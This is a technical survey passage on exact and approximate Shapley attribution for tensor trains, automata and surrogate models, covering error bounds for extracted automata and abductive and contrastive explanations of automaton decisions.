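*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, by Marzouk and colleagues, gives an exact algorithm for interventional scores when both the model and the background are tensor networks. Each position gets a small tensor that switches between the input's symbol and the background's. Its four indices are the input's symbol, a bit for whether the coalition contains the position, the background's symbol, and the symbol the model reads. An entry is 1 if the model reads the symbol that the bit selects, and 0 otherwise. Connecting these tensors to the model and the background gives a single network that represents v(S) for every input and coalition.

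A separate tensor train encodes the Shapley weights, which are positive for coalitions that contain position i and negative for the others. Contracting this train with the network for v gives the scores of all positions for all inputs, and fixing the symbols of a particular input selects its scores.

The printed weights contain the same error as the 2024 paper's Shapley formula, so the tensor train as printed divides by zero for the full coalition. Counting only the coalition members other than i fixes this. The stated bond dimension of n² is still enough, because there are n choices of i and n possible counts.

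Building the combined network takes polynomial time, but contracting it may not. Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing the scores is #P-hard for general tensor networks. Their proof builds a grid with one row per clause of a logical formula and one column per variable. Each row is an automaton that checks its clause, and each column passes the same truth value to all the rows. The grid is easy to write down, but contracting it from left to right amounts to taking the product of all the automata.

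A train avoids this problem because it has only one row. If the model and the background are trains with bond dimensions s and t, their combination with the switches and the weights is another train, with bond dimension at most n²st. The sequential algorithm for automata does not require the matrices at different positions to be the same, so it also works for trains, with only st joint states.

### Three rounds instead of seven steps

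The new result for trains concerns parallel computation. Evaluating a train from left to right takes one step per position, and each step has to wait for the previous one. But matrix multiplication is associative, so we can place the brackets anywhere. With eight matrices, several processors can share the work like this:

| Round | Products computed at the same time |
|---|---|
| 1 | X₁X₂, X₃X₄, X₅X₆, X₇X₈ |
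| 2 | (X₁X₂)(X₃X₄), (X₅X₆)(X₇X₈) |
| 3 | (X₁X₂X₃X₄)(X₅X₆X₇X₈) |

Both methods perform seven multiplications, but the second finishes in three rounds because each round halves the number of matrices. With 1,024 positions, it takes ten rounds instead of 1,023 steps.

The "ab" counter shows why a processor can work on the middle of a string without knowing what comes before. The product of the matrices for a block of symbols records how many times "ab" occurs in the block, whether the block begins with "b" and whether it ends with "a". The two halves of abaababb, abaa and babb, each contain one "ab". Multiplying the matrix products for the two halves also counts the "ab" that spans the middle, which gives a total of 3.

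Each multiplication can also run in parallel. An entry in the product of two N × N matrices is a sum of N terms. Different processors can compute all the terms at once, then add them in pairs in about log₂N rounds. The total time therefore grows with log n × log N, which is polylogarithmic, meaning that it grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input size. Marzouk and colleagues place the problem in the complexity class NC², which contains problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time proportional to at most the square of that logarithm.

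The tree takes more work in total than a left-to-right pass. Each step of the pass multiplies a row by a matrix, which takes N² multiplications, while each product in the tree multiplies two matrices, which takes N³. In the earlier example with 100 DNA letters and 500 joint states, the tree needs seven rounds instead of about a hundred steps, but about 500 times as many multiplications. The tree should be faster when strings are long, matrices are small and many processors are idle. The paper is theoretical and reports no timings.

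Since weighted automata are tensor trains, the same speedup applies to them. Marzouk and colleagues extend the result to linear recurrent networks, linear models, decision trees and weighted sums of decision trees, with any background that is itself a tensor train, such as an HMM. With equal weights, their formula adds up the trees' outputs, so it covers the number of votes and not the majority label, although they say it covers majority voting.

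### Binarised networks

Trains also make exact scores feasible for some neural networks. In a binarised network, the weights and the outputs of the neurons can only be 1 or −1. Each neuron counts the inputs that agree with its weights and outputs 1 if the count reaches a threshold R. Marzouk and colleagues use R as a measure of sparsity and ask which properties of the network have to be bounded to make its scores tractable:

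| What is bounded | Computing the scores |
|---|---|
| Depth | hard, even with one hidden layer |
| Width | polynomial, but the exponent grows with the width |
| Width and R | polynomial with a fixed exponent, times a factor that depends on width and R |

The positive results come from converting the network into a tensor train. The train reads the inputs from left to right and keeps one counter for each neuron in the first hidden layer. A counter can stop at R, so W neurons need at most (R + 1)ᵂ combinations of counts. After the last input, the counters determine the first layer's outputs, which determine the network's output. A lookup table with 2ᵂ rows can store the network's output for each case, and filling each row takes one run of the remaining layers.

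Depth therefore matters little, because it only affects how long it takes to fill the table. By this argument, only the first hidden layer has to be narrow, but it has to be very narrow. With R = 5, three neurons need 216 combinations and ten need more than 60 million. With R = 50, three neurons need 132,651.

To prove that bounding the depth doesn't help, Marzouk and colleagues encode a 3-SAT formula as a network. One hidden neuron per clause checks whether at least one of its three conditions holds, and the output neuron checks whether all the clauses do. Under a uniform background, the number of solutions to the formula can be computed from the scores. The network has only one hidden layer, but its width equals the number of clauses.

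A small change to this construction shows that bounding R alone doesn't help either. If each hidden neuron instead detects that all three conditions fail, and the output neuron detects whether any clause has failed, then no threshold exceeds 3. (Both versions leave most inputs unconnected to a given neuron, although the paper's definition of a binarised network gives every connection a weight of 1 or −1.)

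### Scores for pairs of positions

A score for a single position can hide how it works together with others. An interaction score measures how much the effect of one position changes when another is kept. For positions i and j, the Shapley interaction index is

Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

over all coalitions S that contain neither i nor j. The weights add up to 1, so this is an average. A positive value means that the two positions contribute more together than separately. For the "ab" counter on aab with the uniform background, the index can be computed from the original table of values:

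| Pair | Other position missing | Other position kept | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The middle "a" has a Shapley score of zero, but the index shows that it interacts with both of its neighbours.

For an automaton or a train, computing an interaction takes about as much work as computing a score. The matrix product contains a difference like Fᵢ − M at both i and j instead of only at i. For positions 2 and 3 of aab, the resulting polynomial is (1 + x)/4, whose two coefficients are the values in the last row of the table.

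### TN-SHAP

Heidari and colleagues use these calculations to explain models that are not tensor networks. Their method, TN-SHAP, fits a small tensor network to the model's behaviour near one input, then computes exact scores for this surrogate.

Each input is a table row of numerical features. Each value x enters the surrogate as a pair (φ(x), 1), where φ(x) is either x or the output of a small learned function, and the surrogate is linear in each pair separately. Replacing the pair with (0, 1) removes the feature. If the data are standardised and φ(0) = 0, this sets the feature to its average, so the results are baseline scores.

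To score feature i, TN-SHAP gives every other feature the pair (tφ(x), t + 1), which is t times the pair for a present feature plus the pair for a missing one. The difference between the surrogate's outputs with and without feature i is then a polynomial in t, the counterpart of P(x) for automata. Its values at n points determine the coefficients, and each point requires two runs of the surrogate. One score therefore takes 2n runs and the solution of n linear equations, or

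O(n · poly(χ) + n²)

operations, where χ measures the surrogate's bond dimensions and poly(χ) is the cost of one run. All n scores take 2n² runs. A pair takes 4(n − 1) runs, or n − 1 if the differences go directly into the network.

The paper's derivation is correct, but its printed algorithm leaves the second entry of each pair at 1 instead of t + 1, which gives wrong scores. For the function x₁x₂ + x₁ at the input (1, 1), it gives the first feature a score of 1, but the correct score is 1.5. A second entry of 1 does give correct scores if we integrate the polynomial from 0 to 1, as Heidari and Rabusseau do in their later method, instead of weighting its coefficients.

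In the main experiments, Heidari and colleagues explain neural networks trained on datasets about concrete, the heating of buildings and diabetes, each with eight or ten features. The surrogates are tree-shaped tensor networks with bond dimension 16. Each is fitted with about 250 runs of the model and reused for 100 neighbouring inputs. Heidari and colleagues compare this approach with several sampling methods, including KernelSHAP-IQ, which estimates scores by regression on sampled coalitions. The table gives the results for diabetes. Cosine similarity is 1 when the estimated scores are proportional to the exact ones, and the times in brackets include each input's share of the training time.

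| | TN-SHAP | KernelSHAP-IQ, 100 model runs | KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, single features | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| Similarity, pairs | 0.637 | 0.498 | 0.633 |
| Similarity, triples | 0.143 | 0.085 | 0.175 |
| Time, single features | 2.8 ms (68.2 ms) | 87.5 ms | 635 ms |
| Time, pairs | 3.9 ms (69.3 ms) | 87.5 ms | 633 ms |

The speedups of 25 to 1,000 times in Heidari and colleagues' abstract exclude training time. With training included, TN-SHAP is about 1.3 times as fast as KernelSHAP-IQ with 100 runs and about nine times as fast as KernelSHAP-IQ with 1,000.

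The accuracy comparison is also less informative than it looks. Ten features have only 1,024 coalitions, so KernelSHAP-IQ should find the exact scores for single features with 2,000 or 10,000 runs. Yet its similarity to the reference scores stays at 0.992, and a Monte Carlo method reaches the same figures. The sampling methods probably fill in missing features differently from the way the reference scores do, so some of their apparent error would come from using a different value function.

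TN-SHAP's scores are accurate here for single features but unreliable for pairs. In Heidari and colleagues' appendix, the similarity for pairs falls from about 0.71 without a learned φ to 0.67 with the one-dimensional version they recommend, although they say that a learned φ improves the scores for pairs. A version with four outputs reached 0.79.

Larger bond dimensions help as well. In a test on a known tensor network, a surrogate with bond dimension 3 explained 96% of the variance in single scores but only 74% in scores for triples. With bond dimension 5, both figures were at least 99%.

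TN-SHAP is more useful when there are too many features to enumerate coalitions. On synthetic functions that a tensor network can represent exactly, its attribution time, again excluding training, rose from 3.5 ms for 10 features to 19.7 ms for 50, while KernelSHAP-IQ's rose from 18.7 to 447 ms. Heidari and colleagues also fitted tensor trains to functions of 50 or 100 variables, only a tenth of which mattered. With ten model runs per variable, they could identify on average between 64% and 98% of the relevant variables from the scores, depending on the function.

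The shape of the surrogate also matters. To explain models that classify molecules, Heidari and Rabusseau use a tensor network with one node per atom and one edge per chemical bond. The network learns v directly, so its input is which atoms are present, not their features. A train is a poor fit for a ring of atoms because each cut in the train corresponds to cutting the ring in two places. If a ring-shaped network needs bond dimension χ, a train generally needs about χ².

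On small molecules, the similarity between the surrogate's scores and the exact values was above 0.99 for single atoms and about 0.96 for pairs. But each molecule needs its own surrogate. In a test on 20 molecules, answering one query with a surrogate took 198 seconds including training, compared with 11.6 seconds for GraphSHAP-IQ, an exact method for graph networks. The two methods took about the same total time for 20 queries on the same molecule, and the surrogate was almost three times as fast for 100. With a training setup that needed less compute, the surrogate matched GraphSHAP-IQ's total time at about five queries. Since the scores for a given molecule don't change, a user who stores them has little reason to repeat a query.

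## What scores computed on an extracted automaton say about the network

An exact score for a surrogate is informative about the original model only if the two models are close on the strings that the score depends on. Let f be the network, f̂ the automaton extracted from it, and D = f − f̂ the difference between their outputs. All three value functions are linear in the model, so

φᵢ(f) − φᵢ(f̂) = φᵢ(D)

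The error in a score is therefore itself a Shapley score, and we can bound it by looking at D alone.

### If the automaton is close on every string

Suppose D lies between −e and e on every string of the input's length. Each v(S) computed for D is an average of D's values on such strings, so it also lies between −e and e. Revealing a symbol therefore changes v(S) by at most 2e. A score is an average of these changes, so no score is off by more than 2e.

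The error can reach 2e. Let D equal e on strings that have the input's symbol at position i and −e on all others, and let the reference string have a different symbol there. Revealing position i then raises D from −e to e in every context, so the position's baseline score is off by exactly 2e.

A gap of more than 2e between two scores on the automaton guarantees that they have the same order on the network. The difference φᵢ − φⱼ is a weighted average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over the coalitions S that contain neither position. For D, none of these terms exceeds 2e, so the errors in the two scores differ by at most 2e. Bounding each error separately by 2e would require a gap of more than 4e. The counterexample search of Okudono and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.05. If that tolerance holds on every string, which the search cannot guarantee, a gap of more than 0.1 settles the order of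 two symbols.

A constant offset between the models doesn't affect the scores, because it cancels in every change in output. So we can replace 2e with the difference between the largest and smallest values of D.

The two-state approximation of the "ab" counter, which came from dropping the smallest singular value, shows how loose the bound can be. Under the uniform background, the scores for aab are:

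| | First a | Second a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counter | 0.125 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Two-state automaton | 0.137 | 0 | 0.184 |

On strings of length three, D ranges from −0.17 (on aaa) to 0.64 (on aba), so the bound allows an error of 0.81, but the largest actual error is 0.19. The automaton still ranks the three symbols in the correct order, although it gives the "b" only half the credit it should get.

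Errors that follow no pattern across coalitions mostly cancel. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (2020) proves a version of this, showing that Shapley scores have small errors on average if the errors in v are spread out evenly. For 20 positions, if the errors in the values v(S) are independent and have typical size e, the typical error in a score is about e/10. An extracted automaton's errors probably do follow a pattern, because they come from distinctions its states fail to make.

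### Why a small average error guarantees much less

We can't check D on every string, so in practice we know at most its average size over a sample. That average can be very misleading for conditional scores. If |D| averages η over the background, the conditional value of D on a pattern p can be as large as η/P(p), where P(p) is the pattern's probability.

If the chain repeats each symbol with probability 0.9, and the automaton is right on every string except aab, where its output is too low by 1, then the average error is 0.045, the probability of aab. But aab accounts for 0.9 of the probability of the pattern #ab, so D has a conditional value of 0.9 there. The conditional score of the final "b" is off by 0.52, more than eleven times the average error.

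Morales (2025), in *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations*, proves a related bound for backgrounds with independent positions. The error in a score is at most the root-mean-square size of D times a constant that depends on the input. The theorem is stated for surrogates that drop terms from an expansion of f, but its proof works for any D. Morales calls this a stability result, which is fair for a fixed input length, but the constant grows exponentially with length. Under the uniform background, the smallest constant that works is about 75 for 20 binary symbols and about 61,000 for 20 letters of DNA.

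Errors on typical inputs are much smaller than these constants suggest. If we draw the input from the background, the root-mean-square error of a conditional score is at most the root-mean-square size of D. This holds for any background, because taking a conditional expectation never increases the average square. A small average error therefore keeps most conditional scores accurate, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate score for a particular unusual input, and people often want explanations for unusual inputs.

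Interventional scores lack even this protection when positions depend on each other. Suppose the background produces aaa or bbb with probability 1/2 each, f counts "ab", and the automaton returns 0 on everything. The two models agree on both strings, so the average error is zero. Now explain the input aaa. Filling its wildcards from bbb produces strings such as abb and aba, on which the models disagree. The network's interventional scores are 1/4, 0 and −1/4, while the automaton's are all zero. (The conditional scores are zero for both models.)

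*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) studies the same weakness as a security problem, in which someone alters a model only where data are rare in order to change its explanations. Earlier work had shown that such changes can manipulate scores based on unrealistic inputs. The paper shows that they can also manipulate conditional scores, which some researchers had believed immune, because rare strings can determine a conditional average too. An extracted automaton can also differ from its network only where data are rare, without anyone intending it.

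One response is to average only over strings that are common enough, as *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes. Its scores are robust to changes outside the chosen region. But choosing that region by a minimum probability requires a threshold, which automata can't apply in general.

### What extraction experiments measure

The usual measures of fidelity average over realistic strings. Ayache and colleagues evaluated their automata on test strings and on 2,000 strings sampled from the network. On the truck data, the larger automata gave negative values to over 40% of the evaluation strings, yet perplexity, which rare strings barely affect, stayed close to the best possible. They conclude that the strings with negative values must be extremely unlikely, so treating them as impossible is a good approximation. That is reasonable for a language model, but interventional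 scores may depend on these unlikely strings.

Wei and colleagues mainly measure how often the network and the automaton choose the same class, which puts almost no limit on the errors in scores. The two agree even if the network gives a class a probability of 0.99 and the automaton gives it 0.51. The paper's Jensen–Shannon divergences are more useful. With natural logarithms, the divergence of 0.12 for news titles guarantees an average error below 0.49 in the probability of any one class, and 0.02 for comments guarantees one below 0.2. The true errors may be much smaller, but we can conclude little about scores from these guarantees.

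The result also depends on how finely an experiment compares the models. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) learned automata from GPT-2 and had both kinds of model generate 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1. When only single digits were allowed, statistical tests found no difference between the two distributions. When all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens were allowed, a test that sorted the numbers into 10 bins also found no difference (p = 0.76), but the same test with 20 bins found a clear one. The automaton apparently matched GPT-2 on the first digit but not on later ones.

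### Checking the automaton on filled patterns

A better check for attribution compares the models on the strings that the scores use. For the interventional score of position i, it works as follows:

1. Put the positions in random order, keep the input's symbols at the positions before i, and write a wildcard everywhere else.
2. Draw a background string and fill the wildcards with its symbols. Make a second copy that has the input's symbol at position i.
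3. Run both models on both strings and record how much D changes between them.

The average change is an unbiased estimate of φᵢ(D), the error in the automaton's score. For baseline scores, the reference string replaces the random one. For conditional scores, the fillers have to be drawn from the background conditional on the kept symbols, separately for each of the two strings.

For the two-state automaton and the third symbol of aab, the pattern a## and the background string baa give the strings aaa and aab. D rises from −0.17 on aaa to 0.36 on aab, a change of 0.53. The weighted average of this change over all patterns and background strings is 0.19, which is the difference between the two scores in the table.

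The estimate can also correct the score. Adding it to the automaton's exact score gives an unbiased estimate of the network's score, a method statisticians call control variates. A poor automaton makes the procedure slower but doesn't bias the result.

There seems to be no published experiment that compares Shapley scores computed on an extracted automaton with those of its network, by this method or any other. Baumgartner and Verwer (2024), in *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries*, note that explainable machine learning uses automata as surrogates for neural language models, but this does not show that the surrogates are accurate. Marzouk and de la Higuera describe their proof as easy to turn into a practical algorithm but report no test on a network. Marzouk and colleagues accept that many would consider automata a niche class of models. They defend the relevance of automata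 partly by pointing to decision trees and linear models, which convert to automata exactly and so have no surrogate error.

The adversarial experiment by Wei and colleagues comes closest to testing word scores computed on an extracted automaton, but it doesn't test them. In every condition, they used their influence scores to choose which words to replace, and they varied only the substitutes. To test the scores, they would also have needed a condition that replaced words chosen at random or by another attribution method.

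### Estimating scores on the network itself

The same sampling procedure, applied to f instead of D, needs no automaton at all. This is permutation sampling. If the network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, each recorded change lies between −1 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality, the bound behind the earlier figure of 74,000 random orders, shows that

2 ln(2/δ) / e²

samples keep the error of one score below e with probability at least 1 − δ. For e = δ = 0.05, this is about 2,950 samples. If |D| never exceeds 0.1 on the filled strings, the corrected automaton score needs only about 120 samples for the same accuracy. Since nobody knows that limit in advance, a user would have to judge the accuracy from the spread of the recorded changes.

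Revealing the whole input one symbol at a time in a random order takes n + 1 runs and gives an estimate of every position's score. For 20 symbols, 2,950 orders take about 62,000 runs. For all 20 scores to be accurate together with 95% probability, the bound requires about 5,350 orders, or 112,000 runs.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, uses regression instead. It samples coalitions, computes or estimates v(S) for each, and fits a linear function with one coefficient per position. *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (2024) describes it as a weighted least-squares problem whose coefficients are the Shapley scores. A coalition of m positions gets the weight

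(n − 1) / [ C(n, m) m (n − m) ]

where C(n, m) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit has to match those two values exactly. With all coalitions included, the coefficients are the exact scores. With a sample, they are estimates.

TimeSHAP adapts KernelSHAP to recurrent networks. It saves work on long sequences by treating the early positions as a single block when their combined effect is small.

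### SHAP zero

Sampling methods have to query the model again for every input. In *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost*, Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues (2025) instead query the model many times up front and reuse the results for each input. Their surrogate is a sum of a few Fourier terms rather than an automaton.

The "ab" counter shows the idea. Write sⱼ = 1 if position j holds an "a" and −1 if it holds a "b". On strings of length three, the count is

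f = 1/2 + s₁/4 − s₃/4 − s₁s₂/4 − s₂s₃/4

This is its Fourier expansion. Under a uniform background, the value of each term divides equally among the positions in it. For aab, the terms −s₃/4 and −s₂s₃/4 each equal 1/4. The third position gets all of the first term and half of the second, for a total of 3/8, as before. Morales proves the same rule for any background with independent positions, using other functions in place of the signs.

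On strings of 20 symbols, the counter's expansion has 22 non-zero terms out of a possible 1,048,576. Tsui and colleagues argue that models of biological sequences are also close to sparse, because only a few groups of positions interact. Their algorithm, SHAP zero, finds the s largest terms and needs a number of model runs proportional to sn². It evaluates the model on regularly spaced subsets of strings, so the coefficients add up in groups. If a group contains only one non-zero coefficient, the algorithm can identify it and subtract it from the other groups, which often isolates more coefficients.

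SHAP zero was tested on three models. TIGER predicts how well guide RNAs work in gene editing, inDelphi predicts how cells repair cut DNA, and Tranception predicts the fitness of proteins. The times below are averages per explained sequence and include a share of the time taken by the initial runs.

| | TIGER | inDelphi | Tranception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 26 | 40 | 10 |
| Initial model runs | 6 million | 4 million | 800,000 |
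| SHAP zero | 6.5 s | 40 min | 5.2 min |
| KernelSHAP | 109 s | 55 min | 17.7 min |
| Correlation of their scores | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The time SHAP zero saves depends mostly on how many sequences share its initial computation. If the average for TIGER covers the 1,038 test sequences, SHAP zero took about 1.9 hours in total, as long as KernelSHAP needs for about 60 sequences. The advantage is much larger for interactions, where SHAP-IQ, a sampling method, took two hours per sequence on TIGER. But methods that use the network's internal structure, such as DeepSHAP, are so fast that Tsui and colleagues expect SHAP zero to save time over them only beyond 25,000 sequences.

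The correlations reflect more than surrogate error. KernelSHAP estimates its scores, and in these tests it filled missing positions from real sequences, while SHAP zero assumes that all symbols are equally likely. Tsui and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods approximate slightly different quantities.

Tsui and colleagues also report that one surrogate method, FastSHAP, failed. It trains a network to predict the model's output when some of the input is missing, but its scores had correlations of −0.39, 0.08 and 0.03 with KernelSHAP's on the three models. They say this is because sequence models are sensitive to a few crucial positions, and that a surrogate can learn this sensitivity only from a vast number of partial inputs. An automaton extracted from ordinary strings could have the same problem.

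The method for interventional scores also works on Fourier terms. Each term is a product with one factor per position, so it is a tensor train with a single state. Once the terms are known, the method can explain them one at a time under any HMM. Tsui and colleagues say that using the training distribution as the background would require new sparse Fourier algorithms, but these would be needed, if at all, only to find the terms. Surrogate error is again a problem, since terms that fit well on uniformly random strings may fit badly on realistic ones.

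### When an automaton is worth extracting

Like SHAP zero, an automaton requires a large initial computation and saves network runs only if it is used to explain many inputs. Spectral extraction with 800 beginnings, 800 endings and 23 symbols takes up to 15 million network runs, as many as permutation sampling needs for about 250 inputs of 20 symbols at the accuracy above. For fewer inputs, sampling on the network takes fewer runs and has no surrogate error.

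Scores computed exactly on an extracted automaton can still be wrong for the network. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) splits the error of a similar method, which samples from a neural surrogate, into sampling error and surrogate bias. Only the sampling error vanishes as the number of samples grows. Exact computation on an automaton likewise removes the sampling error but not the bias. This is useful if the surrogate error is already tiny, or if the automaton is the model in use. The second case is plausible because an extracted automaton can run much faster than its network.

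The automaton has a clearer advantage for global scores. To estimate the average of a squared score over random inputs by sampling, we need two independent estimates per input, because squaring a single noisy estimate inflates the result. With the automaton, we can compute the average in one calculation. A small average error is also more meaningful for global scores, at least conditional ones, because they average over the same typical inputs as the error does.

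The automaton's advantage is smaller for individual conditional scores. If the background is a Markov chain, it is easy to draw fillers that fit the kept symbols, so sampling on the network works too. Sampling also works for HMM backgrounds, for which exact conditional scores are hard to compute even on an automaton.

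## Wildcard patterns used as explanations in their own right

A pattern can also explain a decision without scores. If an automaton accepts every string that matches a#b, then the "a" and the "b" guarantee acceptance, whatever the middle symbol is. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) develops two kinds of explanation from this idea, for deterministic automata that accept or reject each string.

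An abductive explanation shows why the model made a decision. It is a minimal set of positions whose symbols guarantee the decision as long as they stay the same. A contrastive explanation shows how the decision could change. It is a minimal set of positions whose symbols can be changed to flip the decision while all other symbols stay the same. A set is minimal if no position can be left out, so two minimal sets can differ in size.

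Suppose the input is aab and the decision is "contains ab". In strings of length three, "ab" occurs at most once, so the decision equals the count from the running example. A pattern therefore guarantees acceptance exactly when its average under the uniform background is 1, which holds for a#b, #ab and aab. The first two are minimal, so the abductive explanations are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The contrastive explanations are {3}, because aaa contains no "ab", and {1, 2}, because bbb contains none. The set {1, 2} is minimal because changing only the first symbol or only the second never flips the decision.

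Each family determines the other. A pattern guarantees the decision exactly when its wildcards don't cover any contrastive set, so its kept positions must form a hitting set, meaning they include at least one member of every contrastive set. The minimal hitting sets of {3} and {1, 2} are {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and those of {1, 3} and {2, 3} are {3} and {1, 2}. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this duality for classifiers in general, and Cuartas Granada and colleagues apply it to automata.

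### Finding one explanation

To test a pattern, we check whether the automaton accepts every string that matches it. We can do this by tracking which states the automaton could be in after each symbol. The automaton for "contains ab" needs three states: no useful symbol yet, last symbol "a", and "ab" found. On a#b, it is in the second state after the first symbol, in the second or third after the wildcard, and must be in the third after the "b". On aa#, it may end in the second state, so this pattern does not guarantee acceptance.

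The algorithm of Cuartas Granada and colleagues starts with every symbol in place and tries replacing each in turn with a wildcard. It keeps the wildcard if the pattern still passes the test and restores the symbol otherwise. For aab, working from left to right gives #ab, while starting with the second position gives a#b. One pass is enough because a symbol that can't be replaced now still can't be replaced after more wildcards are added. For an automaton with m states, an alphabet of k symbols and an input of length n, the time is proportional to kmn for each test and kmn² for the whole search. A mirror-image procedure finds one contrastive explanation in the same time.

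This speed depends on having the automaton. When the language is given as a regular expression and a wildcard can stand for a string of any length, finding a single abductive explanation is PSPACE-hard. This is because a pattern made only of wildcards is sufficient only if the expression matches every string, and checking that is PSPACE-complete.

### How much a wildcard may stand for

So far each wildcard has stood for exactly one symbol. The framework allows other choices because it defines an explanation as a language from a family of candidates. An abductive explanation is a largest candidate that contains the input and lies inside the accepted language. If every regular language were a candidate, the explanation would always be the whole accepted language, which explains nothing. Cuartas Granada and colleagues therefore restrict the candidates to patterns made by replacing some of the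 input's symbols with wildcards. They study three families, in which a wildcard stands for exactly one symbol, one or more, or zero or more.

Whether wildcards stand for single symbols or longer strings can change the explanation. One of the paper's automata, over the letters a to z, accepts words of four forms: abcd+, ab[c-z]e+, bc+da and bc+, where + means one or more of the letter before it and [c-z] means any letter from c to z. It rejects ceccd. With single-symbol wildcards, the "e" in second place explains the rejection on its own, since no accepted word of length five has an "e" there. If wildcards can stand for longer strings, the "e" alone is not enough, because the same pattern also matches abeeee, which the automaton accepts. Keeping "ec" is enough, because no accepted word contains it.

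Wider wildcards can only make a given pattern harder to guarantee and a given change more powerful. In one of the paper's mazes, where a string is a sequence of moves, the smallest correction of a failed path changes moves 8, 11 and 13 if each can be replaced by only a single move. If a move can be replaced by several, changing move 13 is enough. For aab the three families agree, because any string over {a, b} that starts with "a" and ends with "b" contains "ab".

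### Why not read the automaton instead?

An automaton's path records every state it passed through, but not which symbols mattered to the decision. A decision can also have a short explanation even when the automaton is very large. For example, a deterministic automaton that checks whether the n-th symbol from the end is an "a" needs at least 2ⁿ states, yet each of its decisions has a single explanation, which contains only one position.

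The number of edits needed to change the decision can mislead too. Suppose an automaton accepts strings that contain ten "a"s in a row, and the input is twenty "b"s. Ten symbols must change before the automaton accepts, but the "b"s at positions 10 and 11 already guarantee rejection, because they leave only nine free positions on either side. (The paper's own choice for this example, positions 1 and n in a string of 2n, doesn't work, since it leaves n free positions at the end.)

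### Listing all explanations

A single abductive explanation depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the positions, so Cuartas Granada and colleagues also list all of them. They use the duality to choose what to test next. Each candidate is a minimal hitting set of the abductive explanations found so far that contains no contrastive explanation already found. If freeing its positions can flip the decision, it is a new contrastive explanation. If not, the remaining positions guarantee the decision, and shrinking them gives a new abductive one. For aab the search can go like this:

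| Positions freed | Pattern | Can the decision flip? | New explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | aab | no | abductive {2, 3} |
| 2 | a#b | no | abductive {1, 3} |
| 3 | aa# | yes | contrastive {3} |
| 1, 2 | ##b | yes | contrastive {1, 2} |

No candidate remains, so both lists are complete. The search can also run the other way round, with abductive explanations as the candidates.

The lists can be exponentially long, even for a small automaton. In the paper's proof, the alphabet is the 52 upper-case and lower-case letters, and the automaton accepts strings of length 26 with "ab" in the first two places, or "cd" in the next two, and so on up to "yz". It rejects the string "ABC...XYZ". Each of the 13 pairs of positions is a contrastive explanation. An abductive explanation has to keep one position from every pair, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 of them. The automaton accepts "abc...xyz", which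 has 13 abductive explanations and 8,192 contrastive ones.

The experiments tested how often this growth matters in practice, with single-symbol wildcards and a limit of ten minutes per input:

| Test | Automata | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting malicious network traffic | one, with 30,590 states, combining 98 signatures | 4 to 2,557 symbols |
| Random words to search for | 64 | 100 to 1,000 symbols |
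| DNA motifs | from 25 datasets | 810 sequences of 62 to 2,000 letters |
| Mazes | 861, from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 | failed paths, five per maze |

On average, an input had 50 abductive explanations of 11 positions each and 255 contrastive ones of 15. Searches that finished took 19 to 24 seconds on average, depending on the variant. About 1,000 of the roughly 4,300 maze paths reached the time limit, as did many inputs that contained none of the random words. By then, a search aimed at abductive explanations had found about 52,000 abductive and 540 contrastive explanations for each of those inputs. A short word missing from a long string can be formed in many separate places, as in the exponential proof.

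The search ran much faster on network traffic, but not on mazes, when it first listed the single positions that can flip the decision. The traffic automaton, the largest the method handled, is nondeterministic, and the software couldn't convert it to a deterministic one, so the polynomial bound doesn't cover that test. Cuartas Granada and colleagues measured only speed, not whether people find the explanations useful.

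When an automaton is extracted from a network, a contrastive explanation is easier to check against the network than an abductive one. A contrastive explanation comes with a specific string on which the automaton's decision flips, and running the network once on that string shows whether the network's decision flips too. An abductive explanation is a claim about every string that matches a pattern. A pattern with ten wildcards over the four DNA letters matches more than a million strings, and the claim is false for the network if the network's decision differs on any one of them.

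### The objection to Shapley scores

A position is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. The duality implies that it also belongs to at least one contrastive explanation. All three positions in aab are relevant, yet the middle "a" has a Shapley score of 0 under the uniform background.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, regard such cases as proof that the scores mislead. They expect any sound measure of importance to give irrelevant features a score of zero and relevant ones a nonzero score. Their first example, a function of three binary features, is equivalent after renaming to "contains ab" on strings of length three. Their two inputs correspond to aab and aaa. The only abductive explanation for aaa is {2, 3}, so the first "a" is irrelevant to the absence of "ab", but its score is 1/8.

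Each of the eight strings of length three has one of two problems. In aab, abb, baa and bba, the middle symbol is relevant but scores zero. In the other four, an irrelevant symbol at one end scores 1/8 or −1/8. A more serious problem occurs when an irrelevant position has a larger absolute score than a relevant one. None of the eight strings has this problem, but Huang and Marques-Silva found functions of four features that do. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for arbitrarily many features.

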